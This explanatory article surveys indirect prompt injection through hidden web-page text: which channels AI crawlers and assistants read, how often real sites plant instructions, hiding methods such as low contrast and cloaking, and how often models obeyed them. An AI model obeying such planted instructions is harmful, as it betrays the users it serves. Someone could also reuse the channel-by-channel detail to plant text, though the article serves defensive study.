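# Hidden text for AI crawlers in sitemaps, image alt text, file names and page metadata

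## How AI systems fetch a web page and where text can sit outside its visible body

A web page is a file of code, and a browser displays only part of it. The rest includes descriptions of pictures, summaries for search engines, and programmers' notes to one another. The server also sends a few lines ahead of the page, which the browser doesn't display either. Search engines have read such text for decades. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read some of it too, because companies collect web pages to train the models and assistants open pages to answer questions. Some people have therefore begun to write text in these places for the models alone, hoping to change what an assistant tells its user or does on the user's behalf.

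A *channel* is any place in a web page, a file or a server's response where someone can put text. *Hidden text* is text that machines receive but an ordinary visitor does not see. Neither term implies bad intent.

### From an address to an answer

A program needs a web page's address before it can request the page. Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes a large free archive of the web, finds addresses in pages it has already crawled, in news feeds and in sitemaps (files in which a site lists its own pages), as Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. An assistant gets its addresses differently. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes the AI company Anthropic's rule that its web fetch tool can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a tool's output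 or earlier search results. The tool therefore cannot open an address that the model has made up. Willison points out that applications often paste untrusted material into the "user's message", which leaves a gap in the rule.

The server then sends HTTP headers, which are short lines giving details such as the file's type and the date it was last changed, followed by the page's HTML code. According to Google's documentation, its crawlers by default read only the first 15 megabytes of a file, and some stop earlier. Few site owners ever reach the 15-megabyte limit.

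Many modern pages are still missing much of their text at this point because JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, has yet to add it. Adobe, citing an analysis of more than half a billion crawler requests that the hosting company Vercel published in late 2024, says the main crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity do not run JavaScript. Adobe sells a product that addresses the problem, and the data are old, but Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a page of developer documentation, also lists pages built by JavaScript as unsupported. So if a script inserts the kettle's price, a shopper sees it but the model may not. Conversely, a normal browser skips the text in a "noscript" block, while a crawler that does not run JavaScript reads it. Adobe recommends putting a summary of the page there.

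Because HTML is long and much of it concerns layout, a converter next turns the page into plain text or Markdown, a light notation for headings, links and lists. *Cloudflare cuts AI token costs by 80% with markdown conversion*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, describes this as a standard step in AI systems. Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, now offers to do the conversion itself. The sample output in Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* opens with the page's description, title and preview image address, all taken from metadata outside the article's visible body.

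Different converters may keep different parts of a page, and one company may use more than one. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the tester rhyannonjoy compared two of Anthropic's fetching tools and concluded that one removes a page's styling code, while in the other that code had filled all the space available for content. This evidence is weak because the test relied on the model's own description of what it had received.

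Finally, the application places the converted text in the model's input, next to the user's question and the developer's instructions, and the model produces an answer. If the system is an agent, which can also take actions, the model may instead open a link or fill in a form. Khodayari and colleagues locate the underlying weakness at this step, because the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page arrive as one run of natural language, and the model cannot reliably tell the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

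### Who is asking for the page

Programs request the kettle page on behalf of AI companies in three ways. A *training crawler* collects pages for the datasets used to train models. A *search-index crawler* stores pages so that a search feature can find them later. In a *live fetch*, an assistant retrieves a page when a user asks about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a separately named robot for each purpose, and Cloudflare's *Bot reference* also sorts Perplexity's robots by purpose. By contrast, Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) explains that Google-Extended is only a name that a site can list in robots.txt, the file of access rules for crawlers, to refuse the use of its pages for AI training. An ordinary Google crawler such as Googlebot still fetches the pages.

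| Operator | Training | Search index | Live fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | Googlebot and others, subject to Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others |

The columns describe purposes, and one visit can serve two of them. OpenAI states that it may use a single crawl for both training and search if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which tabulates Cloudflare's traffic data, attributes 38.9% of AI crawler requests to crawlers with mixed purposes, 47.6% to training, 8.3% to search and 3.7% to user actions.

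The purpose of a fetch matters for hidden text mostly because it affects when the text reaches a model. A training crawler adds the text to an enormous dataset, where it may affect a model months later or not at all. A search index stores the text until someone asks a question that matches it. A live fetch gives the text to the model within seconds, while the model is working on a task and may have tools.

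Live fetches may also be exempt from some of the rules for crawlers. OpenAI notes that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request, and Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file for the same reason. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all its listed robots respect it. According to Google's *Changelog*, the company added Google-Agent to its user-triggered fetchers in March 2026. Agents on Google's servers use this name when they navigate the web and act at a user's request.

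### The channels on one product page

The kettle page has all the usual channels, and each of them has an honest job.

| Channel | What the shop puts there | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Date of the page's last change | Lets a crawler skip a page it already holds |
| Title and page metadata | "Blue enamel kettle, 1.5 litres"; a one-line description; a preview picture | Browser tabs, search results, link previews in messages |
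| Structured data | Price, stock and customer rating in JSON-LD, a machine-readable format | Lets search engines show the price without guessing |
| Comments in the code | A note on where the stock figure comes from | Helps the next programmer |
| Text hidden by styling | Delivery terms in a closed panel | Saves space until the visitor clicks |
| Alt text | "Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle" | Screen readers speak it to blind visitors |
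| File names | blue-enamel-kettle.jpg | Helps staff and image search identify the picture |
| Site-level files | robots.txt, a sitemap, security.txt, perhaps llms.txt | Access rules, a list of pages, a contact for reporting security flaws, a summary for language models |

Browsers don't display HTTP headers, comments or JSON-LD on the page. Other text can be visible or hidden depending on a styling rule elsewhere in the code, and a program has to render the page, or at least work out its styles, to know which. Titles and alt text are borderline cases, since the title appears in the browser tab and most browsers show alt text when an image fails to load.

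People have put instructions for AI systems in nearly all of these places. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found more of them in headers than in any other single channel, though the shop in the example would have to invent a header because the standard ones have no room for a message to a language model. They also found a few in HTML attributes, including alt text.

A careful AI system should not discard all the text that visitors cannot see, because some of it is useful. An online shop might give a photo of a kettle the alt text "Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle". Most visitors don't need these words because they can see the photo, but a blind customer relies on them. An assistant that discarded them would serve that customer worse than a plain screen reader does. If the shop's owner changed the alt text to tell AI systems to recommend this kettle above all others, the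 text would be in the same place and just as hidden, but its content would now be a problem.

Not every message to a machine is an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found many instructions that site owners had apparently written to protect themselves, for instance to stop scrapers from reusing personal details or to expose automated accounts. A filter that treats all hidden text as hostile will therefore misjudge many pages, and it will also miss instructions in visible text.

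### Indirect prompt injection, and three aims of hidden text

*Indirect prompt injection* means planting instructions in content that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else. It is indirect because the writer leaves the text where the system will come across it instead of sending it to the system.

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on making agents robust against such attacks, puts the idea formally. Each attacked run of an agent involves a user's task and an injected task, and there are two scores. Φ_user equals 1 if the agent finishes what the user wanted, and otherwise 0. Φ_adv equals 1 if the agent carries out the injected task, and otherwise 0. Over N attacked runs, the attack success rate is the share in which the injected task succeeds:

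ASR = (1/N) × (Φ_adv in run 1 + Φ_adv in run 2 + … + Φ_adv in run N)

Two scores are necessary because a system can fail the user even when the attack fails. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare the prices of three kettles, and a hidden line on the blue kettle's page tells AI systems to leave out the other two. An assistant that stops when it reads the line scores 0 for both the attacker and the user. A good assistant ignores the line, takes the price from the page and finishes the comparison, which scores 0 for the attacker and 1 for the user. This is harder than resisting a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and refusing is enough, because the assistant still needs the page that contains the hidden line.

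The hidden line in that example gives the model an order. Hidden text can have two other aims, and the definition fits them badly.

One use of hidden text is to plant a false claim. For example, a shop might enter a customer rating in its structured data that no customer gave. A model can repeat the rating without following any command. Because the rating contains no command, it is also harder to find than a hidden instruction. Khodayari and colleagues searched for hidden instructions using nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, most of them variations on telling a model to disregard earlier instructions. That method catches commands well but will miss a lie phrased as an ordinary fact.

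The other is to steer which pages crawlers visit. This targets the crawler's list of addresses and doesn't require a language model to read any text. The owner could list a hundred near-identical pages praising the kettle in a sitemap, hoping that more of them end up in an index or a dataset. Sitemaps can also be used simply as another place to put instructions for models, and Khodayari and colleagues found some instructions in site-level files. Steering instead relies on the sitemap's intended function of telling crawlers which pages exist.

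### Three conditions and their product

For a planted order to have any effect, three things have to happen. The system must fetch the text, the text must survive conversion, and the model must act on it. In terms of probability,

P(effect) = P(fetched) × P(survives, given fetched) × P(acts, given fetched and survived)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the product holds even if the steps influence one another. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that an AI system opens the kettle page in 90% of the cases in which it might, that its converter keeps the hidden line half the time, and that the model follows the line in 2% of the cases in which it reads it:

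0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009

That is 9 cases in 1,000. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a defender who reduces the probability of any one step to zero stops the attack. Even at this low rate, though, 10,000 opportunities would give about 90 successes.

When an AI system searches an index, planted text reaches the model only if the system has visited the page and the search returns the planted passage for the user's question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that ordinary planted text was never retrieved for natural questions across 11 standard document collections. Experiments that give the text directly to the model skip this retrieval step, so their success rates overstate how well the same text would work in practice.

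Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found on real pages, gave the pages to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the server's complete raw response, including headers.

None of these figures is a clean estimate of the last factor. Reducing a page to plain text should delete any instruction in a header, so some of the plain-text runs may have contained nothing to obey. The raw responses were too long for some models, and 25.8% of those runs ended in an error, which is not evidence that the model resisted the instruction. The models were also only asked for a summary and had no tools, and an agent that can act might do better or worse.

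The choice of channel affects both the second and third factors. A line in a header reaches every program that requests the page, but a converter that works only on the page's code never receives it. A simple converter strips the tags and keeps the words between them, so a sentence in the body that a styling rule hides can pass through intact. The sentence also loses the styling that hid it, so it appears alongside the price and delivery terms as if the shop had meant everyone to read it. Khodayari and colleagues think this is why plain text gave the highest rate.

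## A count of hidden instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses

Most early evidence about indirect prompt injection came from experiments in which researchers planted the text themselves. Those experiments established that the technique can work, but they couldn't show how often anyone tries it on a real site. Khodayari and colleagues set out to measure that. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of what Common Crawl collected in October 2025. (A host is one web server name, such as www.example.org, and it may serve many pages.)

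### From phrases to confirmed cases

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of instructions to a language model and found 31,206 matching passages. They checked the matches by hand and kept 15,387, slightly less than half.

This many false alarms is normal for this kind of search, because an article about planted instructions contains the same wording as a planted instruction. Google's security staff ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found that most of the raw matches were harmless passages in research papers, teaching material and security articles. They therefore had Google's Gemini model sort the matches by intent and assess whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and people then reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues left classifiers of this kind for future work, partly because a model may follow the instructions it is meant to classify.

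The confirmed instructions come from 11,722 pages on 2,042 hosts, but not all of those pages come from Common Crawl. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, to widen the collection. Because they went to those two sources looking for cases, only the Common Crawl part can give a rate:

9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion addresses ≈ 8 per million

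That is one page in about 124,000. The rate per host is higher, but even if all 2,042 hosts had come from Common Crawl, they would make up only about one in 12,000 of the hosts the researchers searched.

The 15,387 figure also overstates how many people independently decided to hide instructions. Most of the hosts (68%) had a single instruction, but 16 had more than 100 each. Many of the instructions are copies. To measure this, Khodayari and colleagues removed punctuation, replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, and grouped instructions that shared most of their words. This left 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all instances. The most common template appears 3,504 times on 2,722 pages, and 144 templates appear only once. The researchers saw no evidence of coordination, and people could produce the same pattern by copying a line they had seen elsewhere.

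The average over the whole crawl also differs from the rate a typical assistant encounters. Instructions were rarer than average among the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common beyond rank 100,000. Job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services were exceptions, because some popular sites in those categories also had raised rates. Rates were low for banking and air travel.

### Where the instructions were

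The table combines instances from all three sources, so it may not match the web as a whole. In particular, Censys and Shodan record how servers respond, which may have made instructions in headers easier to find.

| Channel | Instances | Pages | Hosts | Instances per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 6,394 | 1,640 | 4.8 |
| Page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 3,237 | 298 | 15.5 |
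| Structured data | 1,996 | 1,611 | 76 | 26.3 |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 515 | 48 | 14.1 |
| Page metadata, including titles | 221 | 96 | 68 | 3.3 |

Headers account for half of the instances and appear on 80% of the hosts. Site owners had to invent these headers, yet Khodayari and colleagues found only nine different names, and two of them, X-AI and X-LLM, account for 7,557 of the 7,887 cases. A few owners addressed a particular company or product with names such as X-OpenAI and X-ChatGPT. Many owners evidently chose headers for their notes to AI systems, although a converter that works only on the page's code never receives headers, as the earlier section explained.

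The structured data was concentrated on far fewer sites. Most of those instances were in JSON-LD, and the remaining 280 were XML entries on only ten pages. The comments were split almost evenly between HTML (356) and JavaScript (318). In the metadata, many instructions were in the fields that messaging and social media apps read to build a link preview. An instruction there can reach an AI system that never opens the page, such as one that summarises a chat where somebody has posted the link.

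Of the instances in page elements, 2,851 were in "div" blocks, the general-purpose containers used to build most pages, and one was in an image element. Only 284 instances in the whole collection, on 13 sites, were in site-level files such as sitemaps.

The site's own operator wrote 78.4% of the instructions. Another 20.1% were in material that a platform hosts for someone else, such as a job advertisement, and 1.4% came from ordinary users, such as in forum comments. Comments left by attackers on other people's sites make up a very small part of the collection, although discussions of prompt injection often use them as an example. Such comments may be more common on social networks, which Common Crawl mostly doesn't cover.

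### How many a visitor could see

Khodayari and colleagues classed all 10,779 instances in headers, comments, structured data and metadata as invisible, or 70% of the collection. (The total includes eight page titles, which visitors can in fact see in the browser tab.)

To check whether the 4,608 instances in page elements were hidden, the researchers loaded those pages in an automated Chrome browser in January 2026 and waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish. They then checked the size, colour and position of each passage and whether something else covered it. Of the passages they could assess, 2,703 (92%) were hidden and 236 were visible. The remaining pages had lost the text or failed to load.

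Low contrast between the text and its background was the most common method, with 2,397 cases. Another element covered the text in 1,860 cases, the text lay outside the visible area of the page in 1,802, and the font was extremely small in 1,358. These numbers add up to more than 2,703 because writers often combined several methods on one passage.

Two of these tests probably caught some ordinary text. The contrast test flagged anything below a ratio of 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text, but many people can read pale grey text that fails it. The position test compared each passage with the part of the page on the screen, so it may have flagged text that a visitor could reach by scrolling. This test flagged passages on 131 of the 139 hosts with hidden page elements, so the true share of hidden text in page elements may be below 92%. Even if visitors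 could see all 4,608 of those passages, about 70% of the collection would still be hidden in headers, code and metadata.

### What the writers wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. They used a small language model to group texts with similar meanings, and two researchers then labelled each group by hand. An instruction could have more than one label.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
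|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or spoiling its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding earlier instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving the reputation of a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or a system's own instructions | 13 | 10 |

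Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily in their host counts. Since the collection contains 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 of them must have both labels. Since 1,389 hosts have only one instruction, at least 964 hosts must have a single instruction with both labels. One example in the collection asks the model to return random numbers, then declares that any company training on the site gives up its intellectual property. Its writer wanted to spoil the output to keep scrapers away. Much of the disruption on the web therefore seems to be a crude form of defence, which may also affect an assistant that opens the page for a reader.

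Other disruptive texts look like jokes. One is an instruction to print the name of a vegetable five million times. A smaller group of 157 instructions, on 24 hosts, contains commands that would delete files or database tables if a system ran them.

Attempts to expose bots usually ask an AI system to include a certain phrase in its reply. For example, an employer can put such a line in a job advertisement and look for the phrase in the applications. There were 2,499 of these attempts, on 228 hosts. Another 598 instructions, on only 18 hosts, were traps that tell the system to contact an address or do something else that reveals it.

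The reputation group is the closest to the kettle shop's problem in the earlier section. It contains 1,040 instances of product or content promotion, 542 attempts to make the model cite the page as a source, and 502 demands for a positive review. The promotion came from 35 hosts, and the attempts to get cited came from only two. There were also 48 requests, on 23 hosts, for a recruiting system to rank one job candidate above the others. In total, 139 hosts had instructions meant to influence reputation, fewer than six for every million hosts the researchers searched.

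Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99% of the instructions tell the model to abandon its current task, and conclude that defenders should look for such wording first. However, most of the phrases in the original search were variations on that request, so the figure is weak evidence of how people write to AI systems in general. About 43% of the texts also urge the model to drop its restrictions, which is more informative because it describes what else people wrote in the texts the search found.

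### How old the instructions were

To look back from October 2025, Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of 9,681 Common Crawl pages, five more than in their count of affected pages. The instruction was already present in 93.1% of the copies from three months earlier, 77.3% of those from six months earlier, and 65.8% of those from a year earlier.

Some pages had no archived copy, often because they were new. If none of those pages had the instruction a year earlier, the last figure falls to 58.6%. Either way, more than half of the affected pages had contained the text for at least a year, so most of it was not a short-lived trend of autumn 2025.

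The researchers call the instructions highly durable, but their sample includes only instructions that still existed in October 2025. It leaves out any that site owners had added and removed before then, so it can't show how likely a new instruction is to last a year. The visibility check found that 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in page elements, or 34%, had disappeared by January 2026, roughly three months after the crawl. Some belonged to listings that had expired or forms that had changed. An instruction in a header probably lasts longer, because it stays in place until somebody edits the server's settings, but the researchers did not run the same follow-up check on headers.

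### What happened when models read the pages

Khodayari and colleagues used the summary trials described earlier to test whether these instructions work. They removed duplicate instructions, picked one page at random for each remaining instruction, and drew 100 of these pages. Testing each page with 13 models in four formats took 5,200 runs. The researchers then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction and whether it had warned the user about it.

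| Format | Followed the instruction | Ended in an error | Channels that should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | Visible and hidden text in page elements; the title |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | Text in page elements, except where the styling removes it completely |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | Everything except headers |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | Everything |

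Models followed an instruction 81 times across all runs, or in 1.6% of cases. The rate was higher for plain text, which the researchers attribute to the loss of clues that a passage was hidden. HTML shows, for example, that a sentence is inside a comment or that a styling rule makes it one pixel high.

I inferred the last column of the table from how the tools work, because the researchers do not report how many of the 100 instructions remained in each format. They made the plain text with Beautiful Soup, a programming library for reading HTML. On the library's bug tracker, its developer explains that the usual command for extracting text leaves out comments and stylesheets unless the programmer asks for them. Richardson (2021), the library's author, adds that since version 4.9.0 the contents of script blocks, where JSON-LD normally appears, no longer count as part of the page's text. The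 command also skips attributes, which make up most metadata, and headers are not part of the HTML.

Unless the researchers changed these defaults, then, most instructions from headers, comments and structured data were missing from the plain text, and the 3.9% understates how often models obey the instructions that do get through. If *s* is the share of the 100 instructions that survived conversion, the rate among the survivors is

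3.9% ÷ *s*

About 30% of instances in the full collection were in page elements. If *s* = 0.3, the rate among survivors would be 13%. The real share was probably higher, because removing duplicates should have thinned out the much-copied header texts more than the others. If *s* = 0.6, the rate would be 6.5%. Choosing between these values requires knowing where the 100 instructions came from, but the difference is large enough to matter to a company that converts pages to text.

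The missing instructions also affect the comparison between formats. The raw response contained every instruction and the plain text probably did not, so the true gap may be larger than the measured 3.9% to 0.2%. A fairer comparison is between plain text and snapshots. Playwright's *Aria snapshots*, part of the documentation for the browser automation tool that the researchers used, describes a snapshot as a text version of the accessibility tree, the browser's structured list of a page's elements and their labels, made for software such as screen readers. Like plain text, a snapshot leaves out headers, comments and JSON-LD. According to Vitest's *ARIA snapshots*, the documentation of a tool that uses the same kind of snapshot, it also leaves out text that a styling rule stops the browser from displaying at all.

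That kind of rule explains few of the cases. The researchers found it on only 281 of the passages in page elements, compared with 2,397 with low contrast, which should stay in a snapshot. Plain text and snapshots should therefore have contained similar instructions, yet models followed instructions more than three times as often in plain text. This is the best evidence in the trials that structure itself protects a model.

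It is less clear that the protection comes from clues that text is hidden. A snapshot labels each piece of text by role, such as heading or list item, but Playwright's description of the format doesn't mention colour or font size, so a model reading a snapshot probably wouldn't know that a sentence was white text on a white background. The labels may help simply by showing that all of the text comes from a page. The trials didn't test this idea separately.

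### Errors and model size

HTML pages and raw responses were too long for some models. The researchers counted the resulting failed runs as the model not following the instruction, which lowers the rates for both formats.

Excluding the failed runs changes the rates only slightly. Models followed the instruction in about 1.4% of finished runs with HTML and 0.3% of those with raw responses. But the finished runs came disproportionately from stronger models, because small models, which followed the instruction most often in the other formats, also had the most trouble with long inputs.

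As a rough upper limit, if every failed run had finished and models had followed the instruction in 8% of them, the highest rate for any group of models in any format, the overall rates would rise to 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses. Both are still below the 3.9% for plain text. The errors therefore make the structured formats look safer than they are, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

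The 8% rate is for small models reading plain text. Khodayari and colleagues tested three small models, five medium ones, three large ones and two commercial models of undisclosed size, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini. Over all formats, the small models followed 4.2% of the instructions, the large ones 1.2%, and the medium and commercial ones 0.6% each. The other three groups were more vulnerable on plain text alone, where they followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The commercial models followed the instructions in only five of 800 runs, so one or two more would change their place in the ranking.

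The commercial models warned about the instruction in 25.1% of their runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The summary task limits what the rates can show. A summary couldn't reveal whether many of the instructions in the collection were followed, such as those against using the page for training. If the sample of 100 included any of these, they could only count as failures. The sample also gave every distinct instruction equal weight, so the template on 2,722 pages counted no more than a text that appears once.

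With these reservations, the rate for plain text can be combined with the frequency of affected pages. An assistant that summarised a million pages drawn at random from the crawl would meet an instruction on about eight of them and follow 0.3 on average, or one in roughly three million pages. Attackers, however, do not need to rely on random visits. A page that ranks well for a popular question, or a link sent to a chosen victim, will bring an assistant to the instruction every time, and the attack's success then depends only on the model's behaviour. The low frequency is therefore reassuring about ordinary browsing but offers very little reassurance about a targeted attack.

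### What the phrase list missed, and Google's search

The count of 8 pages per million is a lower bound, as Khodayari and colleagues say. A phrase list finds explicit commands in familiar wording. It can miss commands that are disguised, written in languages other than English, or worded in ways nobody thought to include. It also misses text inside pictures and the planted facts described earlier.

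The count also misses instructions on sites that recognise an AI agent and give it different text from what Common Crawl's robot receives, a practice called cloaking. An attacker with any skill has good reason to do this, since it hides the instruction from researchers. The crawl excludes pages behind a login too, and assistants that handle email or customer accounts work mainly with those pages. The count therefore covers the hidden instructions that are easiest to observe, which may include most of the jokes and protests but few of the serious attacks.

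Outsiders can check some of the work because the researchers have published the instructions with their labels. They left out the web addresses to avoid drawing attention to individual sites, but other researchers can apply for the full data.

Google's search partly confirms these results. Its staff also started from common phrases and found mostly simple texts, which they sorted into harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious texts aimed at data theft or destruction. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Some of the promotional texts seemed to come from automated marketing software. Attempts at data theft were few and unsophisticated, which fits the 13 cases in the other count. Google did not find significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published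 in 2025.

In the helpful guidance category, a site owner tells the model to add relevant context when it summarises the page, which might help the reader. Google classes this as benign but notes that the same method could insert false information or send the user elsewhere. The category has no clear counterpart in the work of Khodayari and colleagues.

Google repeated its search on several versions of the archive and reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google has published only the percentage. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300, and both are increases of 32%. Common Crawl's monthly archives also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for their size, so a larger archive could account for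 part of the increase.

Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more on a user's behalf and attackers can automate their own work. The forecast is plausible, but the 32% figure only weakly supports the predicted rise in numbers and is not evidence about sophistication, which Google found to be low throughout its search.

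## What consumer assistants read from a page and whether they obey it

Khodayari and colleagues gave pages directly to models, but when someone pastes a link into ChatGPT or Gemini, the company's own software fetches and converts the page before the model reads it. The companies publish little about how this software works, so outsiders put markers (unique invented strings) in a page and check which ones appear in the answers. Most of these testers are search marketers who want to know how much of a client's site an assistant can see, but their results also show which hidden text reaches the model.

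### Sixty-two markers on one page

Writesonic, a company that sells software that tracks how AI assistants describe brands, built a test page in March 2026 with a different marker in each of 62 places. Its staff asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Microsoft Copilot to open the page and report what they found. Grok reported the most markers, 22, and ChatGPT the fewest, 13.

| Place of the marker | Assistants that reported it, out of six |
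|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the page | 6 |
| Text that a styling rule makes invisible or transparent | 6 |
| Text that a styling rule removes from display entirely | 5 |
| Page title | 5 |
| "Noscript" block | 4 |
| Alt text of an image | 3 |
| Address of an image | 3 |
| Title for link previews | 2 |
| Meta description, JSON-LD, comments, scripts, stylesheets | 0 |

Text conversion explains most of this pattern. An HTML file has a head, which holds the title, the metadata and usually the JSON-LD, and a body, which holds the page content. According to Writesonic, the converters discard the head, but most of them first copy the title into the text as a heading. That is why the title reached five assistants and the description next to it reached none. The converters also delete script blocks, which normally contain the JSON-LD, so it would usually be lost even if it were in the body.

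ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini read text hidden by styling because, as Writesonic points out, they never run a browser and so never apply the rule that hides it. Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok do load pages in a browser, but they also reported nearly all of the hidden text. They probably take the text from the browser's internal list of page elements, which includes transparent words, rather than from the picture on the screen. Some stylesheets also add words to a page that visitors can read, but only Copilot reported any of these, and only in one of three forms.

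Alt text and image addresses reached the same three assistants, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Markdown writes an image as its alt text followed by its address, which ends in the file name, so a converter that keeps or drops whole images keeps or drops all of these together. ChatGPT may have changed since March, however. In Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, Olivier de Segonzac, co-founder of the marketing consultancy RESONEO, reports from later measurements that alt text survives ChatGPT's conversion.

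The scorecard suggests that most of the planted instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection never reach these assistants on a live fetch. Nearly everything in comments, structured data and metadata would be lost in conversion, and so should the headers, which Writesonic did not test. But about 30% of the instances are in page elements, and most of those would get through, whether or not styling hid them.

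### How much weight the scorecard can bear

Writesonic tested a single page and does not say how many times it asked each assistant. It also asked the assistants directly to list strange codes, which prompts them to look for codes, whereas a shopper's question about a kettle gives them no reason to mention one. An assistant can't guess a marker, so reporting one shows that it read it. But it could also read a marker and leave it out of its answer, so the scores are best read as minimums.

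The company also has an analytics product to sell, which it advertises in the same article. Its scores don't support its conclusion that most of a website does not reach AI, because the 62 places are not equal shares of a website. Ordinary paragraphs, where most sites keep nearly all their content, reached all six assistants. The scorecard lists only 59 places, but its ticks add up to 107, the same as the six assistants' totals combined, so the three missing places presumably scored zero.

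RESONEO's *AI Search crawler test results* (2026) describes an earlier test with similar results. The consultancy put 15 markers on a page in January and sorted the same six assistants into the same groups, according to whether and how they ran a browser. RESONEO found that Copilot, Grok and DeepSeek read data attributes, which are values attached to page elements for scripts to use, but none of the six reported one in Writesonic's test. Gemini at first made up the page's content from its address, and opened the page only after the testers explicitly told it to fetch the content.

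Not every tool reads text hidden by styling. In *Can AI Assistants Actually Read Your Documentation?*, a developer at the security software company Arcjet describes testing the fetch command of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft's consumer Copilot. The command consistently reported a visible marker but never reported one that a styling rule had removed from display. The developer infers that the tool applies stylesheets and drops whatever they hide.

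Server logs can show whether an assistant runs a page's scripts, without relying on what the assistant says about itself. For Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?*, Andre Alpar's team gave each of twelve assistants its own page that no other page linked to. The HTML file contained a false reference number, which a script replaced with the real number fetched from a second address. A request to that second address therefore proved that the assistant had run the script. DeepSeek, ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral reported the real number, while ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta AI, Copilot and Grok reported the false one.

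This seems to contradict Writesonic's test, in which both Copilot and Grok ran scripts. The Copilot results are easy to reconcile, because Writesonic found that Copilot waits only about half a second and does not pick up content that a script requests over the network, and Alpar's page relied on such a request. Grok did run the script, according to the log, but its answer still contained the false number. So a company's machines may process one version of a page while its model answers from another.

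If a script replaces a sentence in the HTML file when the page opens, visitors never see that sentence, but seven of these twelve assistants would read it as the page's content.

### Does structured data reach the model?

The zero for JSON-LD matters because a shop could plant a false rating in structured data, or a scammer a false phone number. Two other relevant tests gave conflicting results.

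In October 2025, the search marketing company searchVIU built a page about an invented line of "GEO Bears" and placed the prices in eight different ways (*Schema Markup and AI in 2025*). One price, €8.99, appeared only in JSON-LD. None of the five systems tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode) returned that price.

The five failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only the ChatGPT and Gemini tests were informative. ChatGPT found the three prices in visible text, and Gemini found those and one that a script inserted. Claude named every product but found no prices, even those in visible text, so its failure to report the €8.99 price doesn't show whether it can read JSON-LD. Perplexity and AI Mode searched their indexes and did not open the page. searchVIU also gives the number of repetitions as ten in one place and five in another. Still, the two informative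 tests agree with Writesonic's later finding.

Mark Williams-Cook got the opposite result in *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*. (GEO, or generative engine optimisation, is marketing aimed at AI answers.) He made a page for a fictional duck-themed T-shirt company and put its address only in a JSON-LD block in the page's head. The block was valid JSON, but its vocabulary was nonsense. For example, it labelled the house number as a reed number. He gave ChatGPT and Perplexity the link and asked for the company's address. Both returned it, and Perplexity attributed it to "the page's embedded structured data".

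Williams-Cook concludes that the assistants read the block as ordinary text, because a program that understood the standard vocabulary should have rejected it. He concedes that a system that tried the vocabulary first and then fell back on the text would give the same answer. Either way, the words in the block reached two assistants. The experiment can no longer be repeated on that page, because so many people have written about it that assistants now add that the company is a joke.

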